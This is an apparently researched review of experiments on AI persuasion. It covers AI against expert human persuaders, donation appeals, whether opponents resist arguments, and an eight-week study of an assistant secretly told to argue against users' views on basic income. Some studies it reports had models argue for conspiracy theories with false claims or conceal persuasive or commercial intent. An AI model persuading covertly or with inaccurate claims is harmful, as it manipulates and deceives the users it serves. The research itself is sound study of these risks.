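Lin and colleagues (2025) studied views of politicians in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*). Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Supporters of each candidate could therefore be assigned a model arguing for either one, as in a matched stance design.

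In the American experiment, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained when Lin and colleagues contacted participants again weeks later. When the researchers stopped the models from using facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half.

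Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the effects in these elections as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. However, other researchers tested those ads, on different people and in different years. Chen, Kalla and Le tested conversations and a campaign video in the same experiment, and found that the models' effect on support for in-state tuition was about one and a half times the video's. The issue and the choice of video may explain some of the discrepancy, but a direct comparison deserves more weight than one across studies.

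### Models against expert persuaders

The most thorough comparison with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners answered three questions on a 0–100 scale about one of ten stances on UK policy, and the researchers averaged the answers. The listeners then exchanged text messages with a model or a person, without being told which, and answered the same questions again. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

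The persuaders included six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all using the information prompt that had done best in the 2025 experiments. The human persuaders came from four groups:

- Random laypeople were online survey workers, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth.
- Selected laypeople were top performers from a tournament in which 1,154 people had held 9,475 conversations over three weeks.
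- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They did about eight hours of paid research on the issues.
- Professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.

The best persuaders in the last three groups could also win up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with an active control group.

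| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The models moved people by about 13 points, and the elite debaters moved them nearly two thirds as far. Skill clearly matters among people, since the tournament's best performers moved listeners 2.5 points further than random laypeople did, but the gap between the debaters and the models was larger than that.

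None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for the models, and the highest was 9.9 points. The statistical model pulls each estimate towards the average for the persuader's group, which can hide an exceptional individual who had only a few conversations. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues removed this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI, so these three are not good evidence that any individual was more persuasive.

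The chat platform may have held human persuaders back. It blocked everyone from copying and pasting, which kept persuaders from using AI-written text but also from pasting in prepared arguments. They couldn't start typing while waiting for a reply, either. Persuaders and listeners were strangers, so the results don't cover persuaders the listener already trusts, such as a friend or family doctor.

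### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The study had no comparison group of debaters who returned without coaching, so practice could account for some of this small gain.

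The leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points in the table can't be read as before and after coaching, because the first uses the AI's average over three experiments and the second uses only its result in the coaching experiment. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. The debaters gained about 1 point, so roughly half of that drop seems to come from the AI doing slightly worse.

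The same experiment also tested an AI constrained to write at about the elite debaters' pace and length. The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message, while the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The platform delayed the constrained AI's replies by an average of 92 seconds, and the researchers adjusted the word limit in its prompt each day until its average length was close to the debaters'. The final average was 55 words.

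The constrained AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), so a sizeable advantage for either side is unlikely. The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one. The constraint changed speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to that difference.

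Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it can fit into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong.

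This explanation doesn't fully account for the tie between the coached debaters and the constrained AI. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 claims, which implies that they made only about 4.6 per conversation afterward. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Information probably explains much of the difference between the two versions of the AI, but the coached debaters must have done something else well to match the constrained one.

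### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Listeners talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The model had instructions to explain what a single donation achieves. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had found this approach effective.

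The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence had a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

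Giving up part of a £1 bonus costs people real money, but only a little. The effect on how much they gave also didn't last. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. On the policy questions, the AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' own effect was no longer detectable.

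### What the fixed stances leave untested

Letting the debaters choose the stances helped the human persuaders, but it probably also raised the AI's result. If the AI would have moved people by only 7 points when arguing the opposite stances, for example, its average over both sides would be 10 points instead of 13.

This problem affects the AI's lead over people less. If an easy stance adds the same number of points to every persuader's effect, those points cancel out when one effect is subtracted from another. But it may not add the same number. The AI seems to win by supplying more facts, so it could lose much of its lead when arguing a side with few facts. Or its lead could grow, because people would run out of material first. An experiment that tests only one side of each topic can't show which would happen.

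Accuracy could also differ on the harder side. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that models that pack more information into their replies may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker or less accurate material. A model would run out sooner when arguing for a side with little evidence. Some models might also hedge, as GPT-4o did when it argued that feminism has gone too far.

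The choice of ten topics adds further uncertainty. The AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten and was significant on every one. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points between topics. If the topics had been a random sample, their selection would add a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is far too small to erase the lead. But they were not a random sample, and the published confidence intervals apply only to these ten stances.

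A matched stance design would fill the gap without more conversations, since every conversation would still count towards the average lead. But the debaters would have to research both sides and would lose the advantage of choosing one.

### The average of seven earlier studies

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases in May 2025 for experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Seven of 112 papers met their criteria, and these included 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. For each comparison they calculated Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the model's average result and the human persuaders' average, divided by the standard deviation of people's answers and slightly corrected for small samples.

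The average *g* comparing models with people was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), so the two were about equally persuasive on average. Both could still have changed their listeners' views a lot, because *g* here measures only the difference between them.

Averaging obscures real differences between the studies. About 76% of the variation in their results is beyond what chance would produce. If the 12 comparisons were equally precise, this figure and the confidence interval would imply that the true differences between AI and human persuasiveness have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Most would then lie between −0.19 and 0.23. On a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a range from a human lead of about 5 points to an AI lead of about 6.

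The evidence is thin for Tadepalli's claim that most of this variation was explained by the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message, and that this is why newer studies find AI ahead. When Hölbling and colleagues tested these factors one at a time, none made a significant difference. Their combined analysis explained 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and they warn that it may overfit.

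The studies also make these factors hard to separate. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results come from single messages, and all the Claude results come from conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The combined analysis implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 after adjusting for format and subject, but this seems more likely to result from the overlap between model, format and subject than from a real difference between the models.

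The newest model in the seven studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their average near zero doesn't contradict the AI advantages that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found later. Their AI beat random laypeople by 8.2 points, or about 0.33 standard deviations if the standard deviation of answers is again 25 points. That is larger than nearly all the differences that are plausible given the earlier studies. Better models, the information prompt or the longer conversations could explain it.

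### Why the numbers don't convert into each other

The 12 comparisons measured different outcomes. Some measured support for a policy or change of attitude, one measured intention to act, and another counted how often people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz. Two measured only how effective a message seemed. Dividing each result by its own standard deviation puts them all on one numerical scale, but rating a vaccination message as effective is still different from changing one's mind about vaccination.

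The same effect can be reported as very different numbers. Suppose an argument moves everyone by 5 points on a 0–100 scale, starting answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and answers before and after correlate at 0.8 once ordinary noise is included.

| Way of reporting the result | Size |
|---|---|
| Points on a 0–100 scale | 5 |
| Steps on a five-point scale | 0.2 |
| Standard deviations of people's answers | 0.20 |
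| Standard deviations of people's changes | 0.32 |
| Share who cross the midpoint, if the average starts at 50 | 7.9 percentage points |
| Share who cross the midpoint, if the average starts at 70 | 5.3 percentage points |

The standard deviation depends on who takes part. If participants start out with similar views, their answers vary less, so the same 5-point shift equals more standard deviations. A study of uncertain people can therefore report a larger standardised effect than a study of the general public, even when both groups moved equally far.

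The share of people converted depends on how many start near the midpoint. If half the audience starts at 20 and the other half at 80, a 5-point shift converts nobody. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that 48% of the listeners who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead on this measure was 16.5 percentage points, about three times its lead in average agreement in the same experiments. These conversion rates include any opponents who would have crossed the midpoint anyway.

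Interpreting odds and percentage reductions also requires a starting point. The 81.7% higher odds in the GPT-4 debates would raise a 50% chance to about 65% and a 20% chance to about 31%. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), whose main analyses included 2,044 believers in conspiracy theories, reports that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo cut belief by about 20%. That is 16 points for someone who starts at 80 and 12 points for someone who starts at 60.

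Some experiments report the same measure, the average movement in points compared with a control group. It ranges from 2.5–4 points for most of the strategies that Argyle and colleagues tested to about 13 points in both the contest with expert persuaders and the conversations about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*. These studies differ in their models, topics, listeners and length of conversation, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

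Effects on actions also can't be inferred from effects on opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations' effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour, and conversations dense with information, which do best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. A researcher who wants to know whether a strategy wins signatures or donations has to measure them directly.

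## Whether people who disagree are harder to move

Most of these experiments average the results for people who already leaned towards the argued side and people who leaned against it. They give little support to the common belief that opponents are much harder to persuade, or to the claim by some psychologists that opposing arguments make opponents more extreme. The evidence against a general backlash is stronger than the evidence about which group moves more.

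### Three predictions

Edwards and Smith, and later Taber and Lodge, found that people search for flaws in arguments they disagree with. If this protects their views, listeners who disagree with an argument should move less than those who already agree. Those who disagree might even think of so many objections that they end up further from the argued side than they started, which researchers call backfire or attitude polarisation. But both groups may instead move towards the argument by similar amounts, or those who disagree may move more because they start further away and have more room on the scale.

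Suppose supporters of a proposition start at 80 out of 100 and opponents at 20. The table shows a pattern of results that would support each prediction. Movement is measured in points towards the argued side, after subtracting the control group's movement.

| Prediction | Supporters hear "for" (aligned) | Opponents hear "against" (aligned) | Supporters hear "against" (misaligned) | Opponents hear "for" (misaligned) |
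|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 4 | 4 | Below 4, or negative | Below 4, or negative |
| Parallel movement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Room to move | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The last row assumes that everyone moves a tenth of the distance to the argued end of the scale.

The pattern has to appear among both supporters and opponents, or it could reflect some other difference between the two groups. If supporters move only 2 points when they hear the case for the proposition, they may have little room left on the scale, or they may be stubborn. The only way to tell is to measure their response to the case against it.

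The predictions also differ in how the gap between the camps changes when both hear the case for the proposition. With parallel movement, supporters end at 84 and opponents at 24, so they are still 60 points apart. With the room pattern, they end at 82 and 28, so the gap shrinks to 54. If opponents instead move 2 points away from the argument while supporters move 4 points towards it, the gap grows to 66. Lasting disagreement isn't evidence of resistance, because the gap can stay the same even when an argument persuades both camps.

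On factual questions, people who doubt a claim can move further than people who believe it, even when both are perfectly unbiased. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true puts the odds at 1 to 4. Evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false doubles those odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. The same evidence takes someone who starts at 80% to 89%. The doubter moves 13 points and the believer 9, although both treated the evidence in the same way.

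### The case for parallel movement

The political scientist Alexander Coppock makes the best-known case for parallel movement in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). The book brings together 23 randomised experiments in which groups with very different starting attitudes changed their minds in similar ways, according to *Alexander Coppock*, a profile by the research network EGAP. Coppock calls backfire "rare to nonexistent". In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue. Just talk data*, he says the evidence for resistance comes from weak research designs.

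Other researchers have also struggled to reproduce backfire, as Velez and Liu (2024) describe in *Confronting Core Issues*. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting misinformation could make some committed people believe it more strongly. Wood and Porter (2019) then looked for the effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and didn't find it.

Coppock's experiments left out cues about which political group backed a message, and such cues might make people resist persuasion. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this by telling people that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message. According to Velez and Liu, this did not make the messages much less persuasive.

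Supporters of the backfire theory can still object that researchers chose the topics. Even a prominent national issue may matter little to a particular participant, and people might defend only the views they care about most.

### Arguments against people's most important views

Velez and Liu met this objection by letting each participant choose the topic. Participants wrote a sentence stating their position on a political issue they cared deeply about. GPT-3, or GPT-3.5 in the last three experiments, turned the sentence into a statement they could rate from 1 to 7, and then wrote arguments about it. The answers covered 66 issues. Participants held these views strongly. In the second experiment, agreement averaged 6.76 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for an issue that participants followed without a strong opinion. About three quarters had held the view for more than four years.

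In the first two experiments, participants read four short arguments for their view, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts. The first experiment, with 1,782 people, reproduced the fault-finding that Taber and Lodge had described. Dismissive comments made up about 9% of responses to supportive arguments and 25% of responses to opposing ones. But the people who read opposing arguments didn't become more extreme. In the second experiment they became slightly less certain, most clearly when the instructions asked them to be fair-minded.

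These two experiments had little chance of detecting a backlash, because participants' certainty had little room to rise. In the first, certainty averaged 97 out of 100 before anyone had read an argument, and 71% of participants had chosen the maximum. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether supportive arguments would have moved people as far as opposing ones.

The other three experiments compared a full paragraph arguing against the participant's view with an unrelated placebo text. In the third experiment, the paragraph was passionate but civil. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 was instructed to be "emotionally charged" and attack what the person had said. A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. The fifth included both styles.

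For the last two experiments, Velez and Liu developed two scales on which few people start at the top. One measures how willing people are to defend their view in situations such as a public interview. The other, which they call extremity, measures what sacrifices people would make for it. The table gives the differences from the placebo group in scale points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Experiment and style | Agreement | Certainty | Willingness to defend | Extremity |
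|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, civil | −0.51 (0.09) | 0.00 (0.07) | – | – |
| Fourth, hostile | – | – | +0.19 (0.07) | +0.18 (0.06) |
| Fifth, civil | – | – | −0.22 (0.09) | +0.09 (0.07) |
| Fifth, hostile | – | – | −0.02 (0.09) | +0.20 (0.07) |

A single civil paragraph arguing against a view lowered readers' agreement with it by half a point on a seven-point scale, even though they had named that view as especially important. The effect was larger among politically knowledgeable people, who should resist the most according to the theory.

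Velez and Liu conclude that opposing arguments polarise people only when the arguments are vitriolic. There is evidence for this, but it is somewhat patchy. Hostile arguments raised extremity in both experiments but raised willingness to defend only in the first. In the fifth experiment, the hostile and civil styles differed by 0.20 points on willingness to defend and by 0.11 on extremity. If the groups were about equally large, only the first difference is statistically significant. Neither measure is the same as agreement. Someone who has just been insulted may be more willing to speak up without being any more convinced.

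Chatbots are usually polite, and polite conversations can bring people who disagree closer together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of 811 and 838 Americans. Chatbots reduced polarisation compared with control groups, and the effect persisted after a month. The chatbots did about as well as fixed texts and as human persuaders with a financial incentive.

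### People who start out unsure

One side of a topic may be more persuasive than the other, whoever is listening. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* shows this well across four experiments with 3,996 participants, because everyone named a theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief started at 55 on average, so people had about as much room to move up as down.

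Neither arguing for a theory nor arguing against it was consistently more effective when the model was free to lie. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, but the standard version did about as well, raising belief by 11.9 points or lowering it by 12.9. Although the averages were similar, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory in the first experiment moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory mostly produced smaller changes in more people.

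Arguments for and against a theory differed more in their ratings than in how far they moved people on average. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of the case for a theory at 4.11 out of 5 and the case against it at 3.84. They also found the model more collaborative when it argued for the theory. The researchers suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the case against a theory challenged their judgement.

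Instructing the model to be accurate made the two sides unequal, mainly by weakening the case for the theories. The share of false claims in that case fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so a model that kept to accurate claims had much less material for them than against them.

A difference in the available evidence could easily look like a difference between people. Suppose an accurate model argues against conspiracy theories to believers and for them to sceptics. The believers would probably move further, and a researcher might conclude that they are more open-minded. But unsure people also move further when the model argues against the theories than when it argues for them, so the difference could come entirely from the evidence.

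Whether the case for or against a theory looks more persuasive also depends on the outcome measured. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The share of participants willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with each of the four models tested, although three of the models increased belief by 16 to 23 points.

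### An advantage that shrinks among supporters

In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, 48% of opponents ended up supporting the stance after talking with the AI, which is some evidence that people who clearly disagree can be persuaded.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among listeners who agreed less to begin with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimate the lead at 8.7 points for a listener at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 points for one at the 75th. They caution that people who already agreed had less room to change. That could explain the whole difference. For example, if those two listeners started at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, they had 70 and 30 points left to move, and a lead proportional to that room would be 2.3 times as large for the first listener, close to the estimated 2.4 times.

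These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, so they don't show how far either moved each kind of listener. The persuaders also always argued the same side of each issue, so the listeners who disagreed with them on any given issue all came from one side.

### Sceptics and believers judging medical claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, a GPT-4o "consultant" argued for one answer over three rounds and took questions, after which the judge answered again. Its assigned answer had a 50% chance of being correct, so it sometimes agreed with the judge's first answer and sometimes didn't. The published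 accuracy figures imply these results:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge ended on the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge, and was right | 135 | 90% |
| Agreed with the judge, but was wrong | 90 | 81% |
| Disagreed with the judge, and was right | 83 | 75% |
| Disagreed with the judge, but was wrong | 140 | 51% |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant disagreed with them. The table suggests that judges were too easily persuaded. They switched to the consultant's answer in about 60% of these sessions, and their accuracy fell because it often talked them out of a correct answer. Rahman and colleagues interpret the drop differently, writing that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance".

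Some of those judges might have changed their answers anyway. Judges abandoned an answer the consultant supported in about 14% of sessions. This rate gives a rough idea of how often people switch for other reasons, and it is well below 60%.

Sceptics were somewhat harder to move than people with mainstream views. By the same calculation, a consultant that disagreed won over 52% of the sceptics and 66% of the others. This difference is uncertain because each judge took part in six or seven consultancy sessions on average, so the results include repeated answers from the same few people. "Sceptic" also describes a person's general view of COVID-19, while agreement with the consultant concerns one claim, and a sceptic can easily agree with some claims, such as that cloth masks work poorly.

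Judges whose first answer was right were less likely to switch to a wrong one if they were confident. After a session with a single consultant, 27% of those with high confidence ended up wrong, compared with 41% of those with low confidence. Hearing both sides also made such switches less common. Among judges with mainstream views, they happened in 22.9% of sessions with a single consultant and 8.6% of sessions in which two copies of GPT-4o argued against each other.

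This experiment is good evidence that people who disagree don't strongly resist persuasion. But it can't show whether they move about as much as people who already agree, or move more because they have more room to. Judges who already gave the consultant's answer could not switch to it, so there was no movement among them to compare.

### Strong convictions and perceived disagreement

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, an experiment with 304 Americans, measured smaller shifts. Participants rated factual claims and opinions on a 0–100 slider, read a short AI response, and rated them again. The AI response was always correct on factual claims, and on opinions it was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's first answer.

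People who thought the AI disagreed with them moved about 25 points further towards its side than people who thought it agreed. This is weaker support for the third prediction than it looks, because people who agreed had much less room to move. Regression to the mean also widens the gap, and there was no control group to measure it. The slider marked people's first answers, which probably reduced the regression.

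Perceived disagreement is also a weaker basis for comparison than actual disagreement. The researchers randomly assigned whether the AI opposed an opinion, but participants reported how they understood its position only after reading the response, and they misread it in about 10% of cases. People who misread a response may differ from those who understood it, and random assignment can't correct for this.

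The same experiment found that people with stronger initial beliefs moved less. This is compatible with the first result because strength measures how far an answer is from the midpoint, not which side it is on, so answers of 10 and 90 are equally strong. If the AI argues for the proposition, someone at 10 can move 90 points toward its position, while someone at 90 can move only 10. The statistical model used a single estimate of how strength related to movement, whether or not people thought the AI agreed with them. That estimate could mainly reflect the lack of room among people who agreed, so it doesn't show that committed opponents resisted. Testing this requires a separate estimate for each group.

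About 19% of the ratings moved away from the AI's side, but this isn't strong evidence that backfire is common, because the figure includes every small slip, such as a supporter going from 90 to 85. Misreading explains some of these shifts, since about 75% of the people who misunderstood the AI's position moved away from its side, compared with 13% of the rest. Without a control group, nobody knows how many of the remaining shifts were noise.

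### Traits that come with a prior belief

Experimenters can randomly choose which argument a person hears, but not what the person already believes. People who oppose a policy may also know more about it, belong to a different party or have less trust in AI. Any of these could change how they respond.

People who trust AI more seem to be easier to persuade. The researchers pooled the four conspiracy experiments and estimated how much belief differed between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. This difference was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of AI use. It was not reliably related to political identity, religiosity or age.

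A matched stance design, in which the model argues both sides to both camps, removes some of these problems. Suppose that, whichever side the model argues, people who trust AI move 10 points toward it and others move 4. If 70% of supporters and 30% of opponents trust AI, supporters move 8.2 points on average and opponents move 5.8. If the model argued only for the proposition, the results would suggest that misaligned listeners are more resistant. In the matched design, the aligned and misaligned averages are both 7 points, because each camp contributes equally to both.

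The design can't remove differences that depend on which side a person hears. Supporters of a policy have usually heard the case for it many times, and opponents the case against it, so another argument for their own side may contain little that is new to them. Arguments for the other side would then be more informative and move them further, even if the scale had no limits. If people distrust an AI only when it contradicts them, that distrust would have the opposite effect.

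### Motives and reasonable doubts

These alternative explanations matter most when researchers want to know why people resist. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise two common experiments on this question. In one, participants read about identical research methods that lead to a conclusion their political side either likes or dislikes. In the other, they read identical information endorsed by either their own side or the other side. If they judge the unwelcome version more harshly, researchers often conclude that political motives distorted their reasoning.

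Random assignment doesn't justify that inference, because changing the conclusion or source of the information changes more than the reader's motive. Suppose someone has read nine sound studies finding that the death penalty deters murder. A tenth that finds no deterrence gives them good reason to suspect a mistake, even if they don't care which answer is right. Tappin and colleagues describe this as a violation of excludability, the assumption that assignment affects people's reasoning only through the motive under study. The same objection applies to the uneven ratings in the capital punishment experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper.

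*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) makes the related point that political identity is often confounded with prior beliefs about the facts. One way to separate bias from reasonable doubt is to measure people's beliefs before and after they receive evidence of known reliability, and compare the change with what an unbiased person would conclude. The two studies in *Bayesian or biased?* did this with partisan political questions. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer and showed little sign of using their skill to defend their own side.

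Despite this critique, the experiment can still validly estimate an argument's effect within each group. If the experimenter randomly assigns some opponents to hear the argument and others to a control conversation, the two sets have the same knowledge, identity and trust on average, so the difference between their final answers estimates the argument's effect on opponents. The same goes for supporters. A campaign deciding whom to talk to can use both estimates without knowing why they differ. But the researcher can't claim that changing only a supporter's prior belief would make them respond like an opponent.

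Testing that claim would require changing prior beliefs at random. For example, a model could argue for a proposition to half of a group of undecided people and against it to the other half, then give everyone the same new argument. The conspiracy experiments came close to this by accident, because the researchers had to correct what they had told people. In the first experiment, after the case for a theory had raised belief, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered it by 19.2 points, compared with a 12.1-point drop among people who heard only the case against a theory. The newly raised beliefs were therefore not resistant, but they were only minutes old, and the researchers had also told these participants that the first model had misled them.

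## Whether the effects carry over to ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a topic the researchers had chosen. The experiments therefore measure how a persuasive conversation affects people, but not how often they would have one otherwise. To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps when comparing the cost of persuading voters through chatbots with the cost of doing so through ordinary campaigning.

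If a share *r* of the population has a conversation that moves people by *e* points on average, the population's average moves by *r* × *e*. A conversation that moves people by 10 points but reaches only 2% of them shifts the average by 0.2 points, less than the 0.5-point shift from a message that moves people by 1 point and reaches half of them. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more because it varies more. Some content reaches hundreds of times as many people as typical content does, but the best messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

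### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

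- In the stealth group (1,422 people), the assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's earlier view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without that instruction.
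- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone else chatted about autumn.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, taxes and money. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had come across the subject after five weeks. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and some suggested questions about the economy, which nearly doubled that share. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, and 44% had one in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The subject came up in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations.

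| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. They detected no effect in seven weekly surveys during the treatment. Dropout doesn't explain the difference between stealth and overt persuasion, since 81% of each group answered the final survey.

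### Why rarity doesn't explain the whole gap

Many people in the stealth group never heard the argument, which lowers the average effect in that group. To correct for this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla divided the average effect by 51 percentage points, the amount by which the instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned side. This gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136) for people who heard that side because of the instruction. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear the assigned side. If hedged mentions of basic income also moved people a little, 0.068 is too high.

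The overt conversation was about ten times as effective as the stealth treatment. Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on people who were reached accounts for a factor of about five. If limited reach were the only cause, the stealth group would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36) rather than 0.034.

The models themselves could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 online participants, a single overt conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the optional one.

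A passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a conversation about the policy. The assistant's sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an overt one. But people who heard the assigned side argued in stealth conversations had about 2.7 of them each, so they may have read roughly 150 words in total. That is around 70% of the overt amount, yet the effect was only about a fifth as large, so the number of words probably isn't the whole explanation. In an overt conversation, the model can also answer objections, which is hard to do in one or two sentences.

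Hiding the intention to persuade may make a model less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants chose a promoted product when the researchers had labelled the sponsored products and told participants about the promotion. The share was 40.7% when the model had instructions to conceal its intent.

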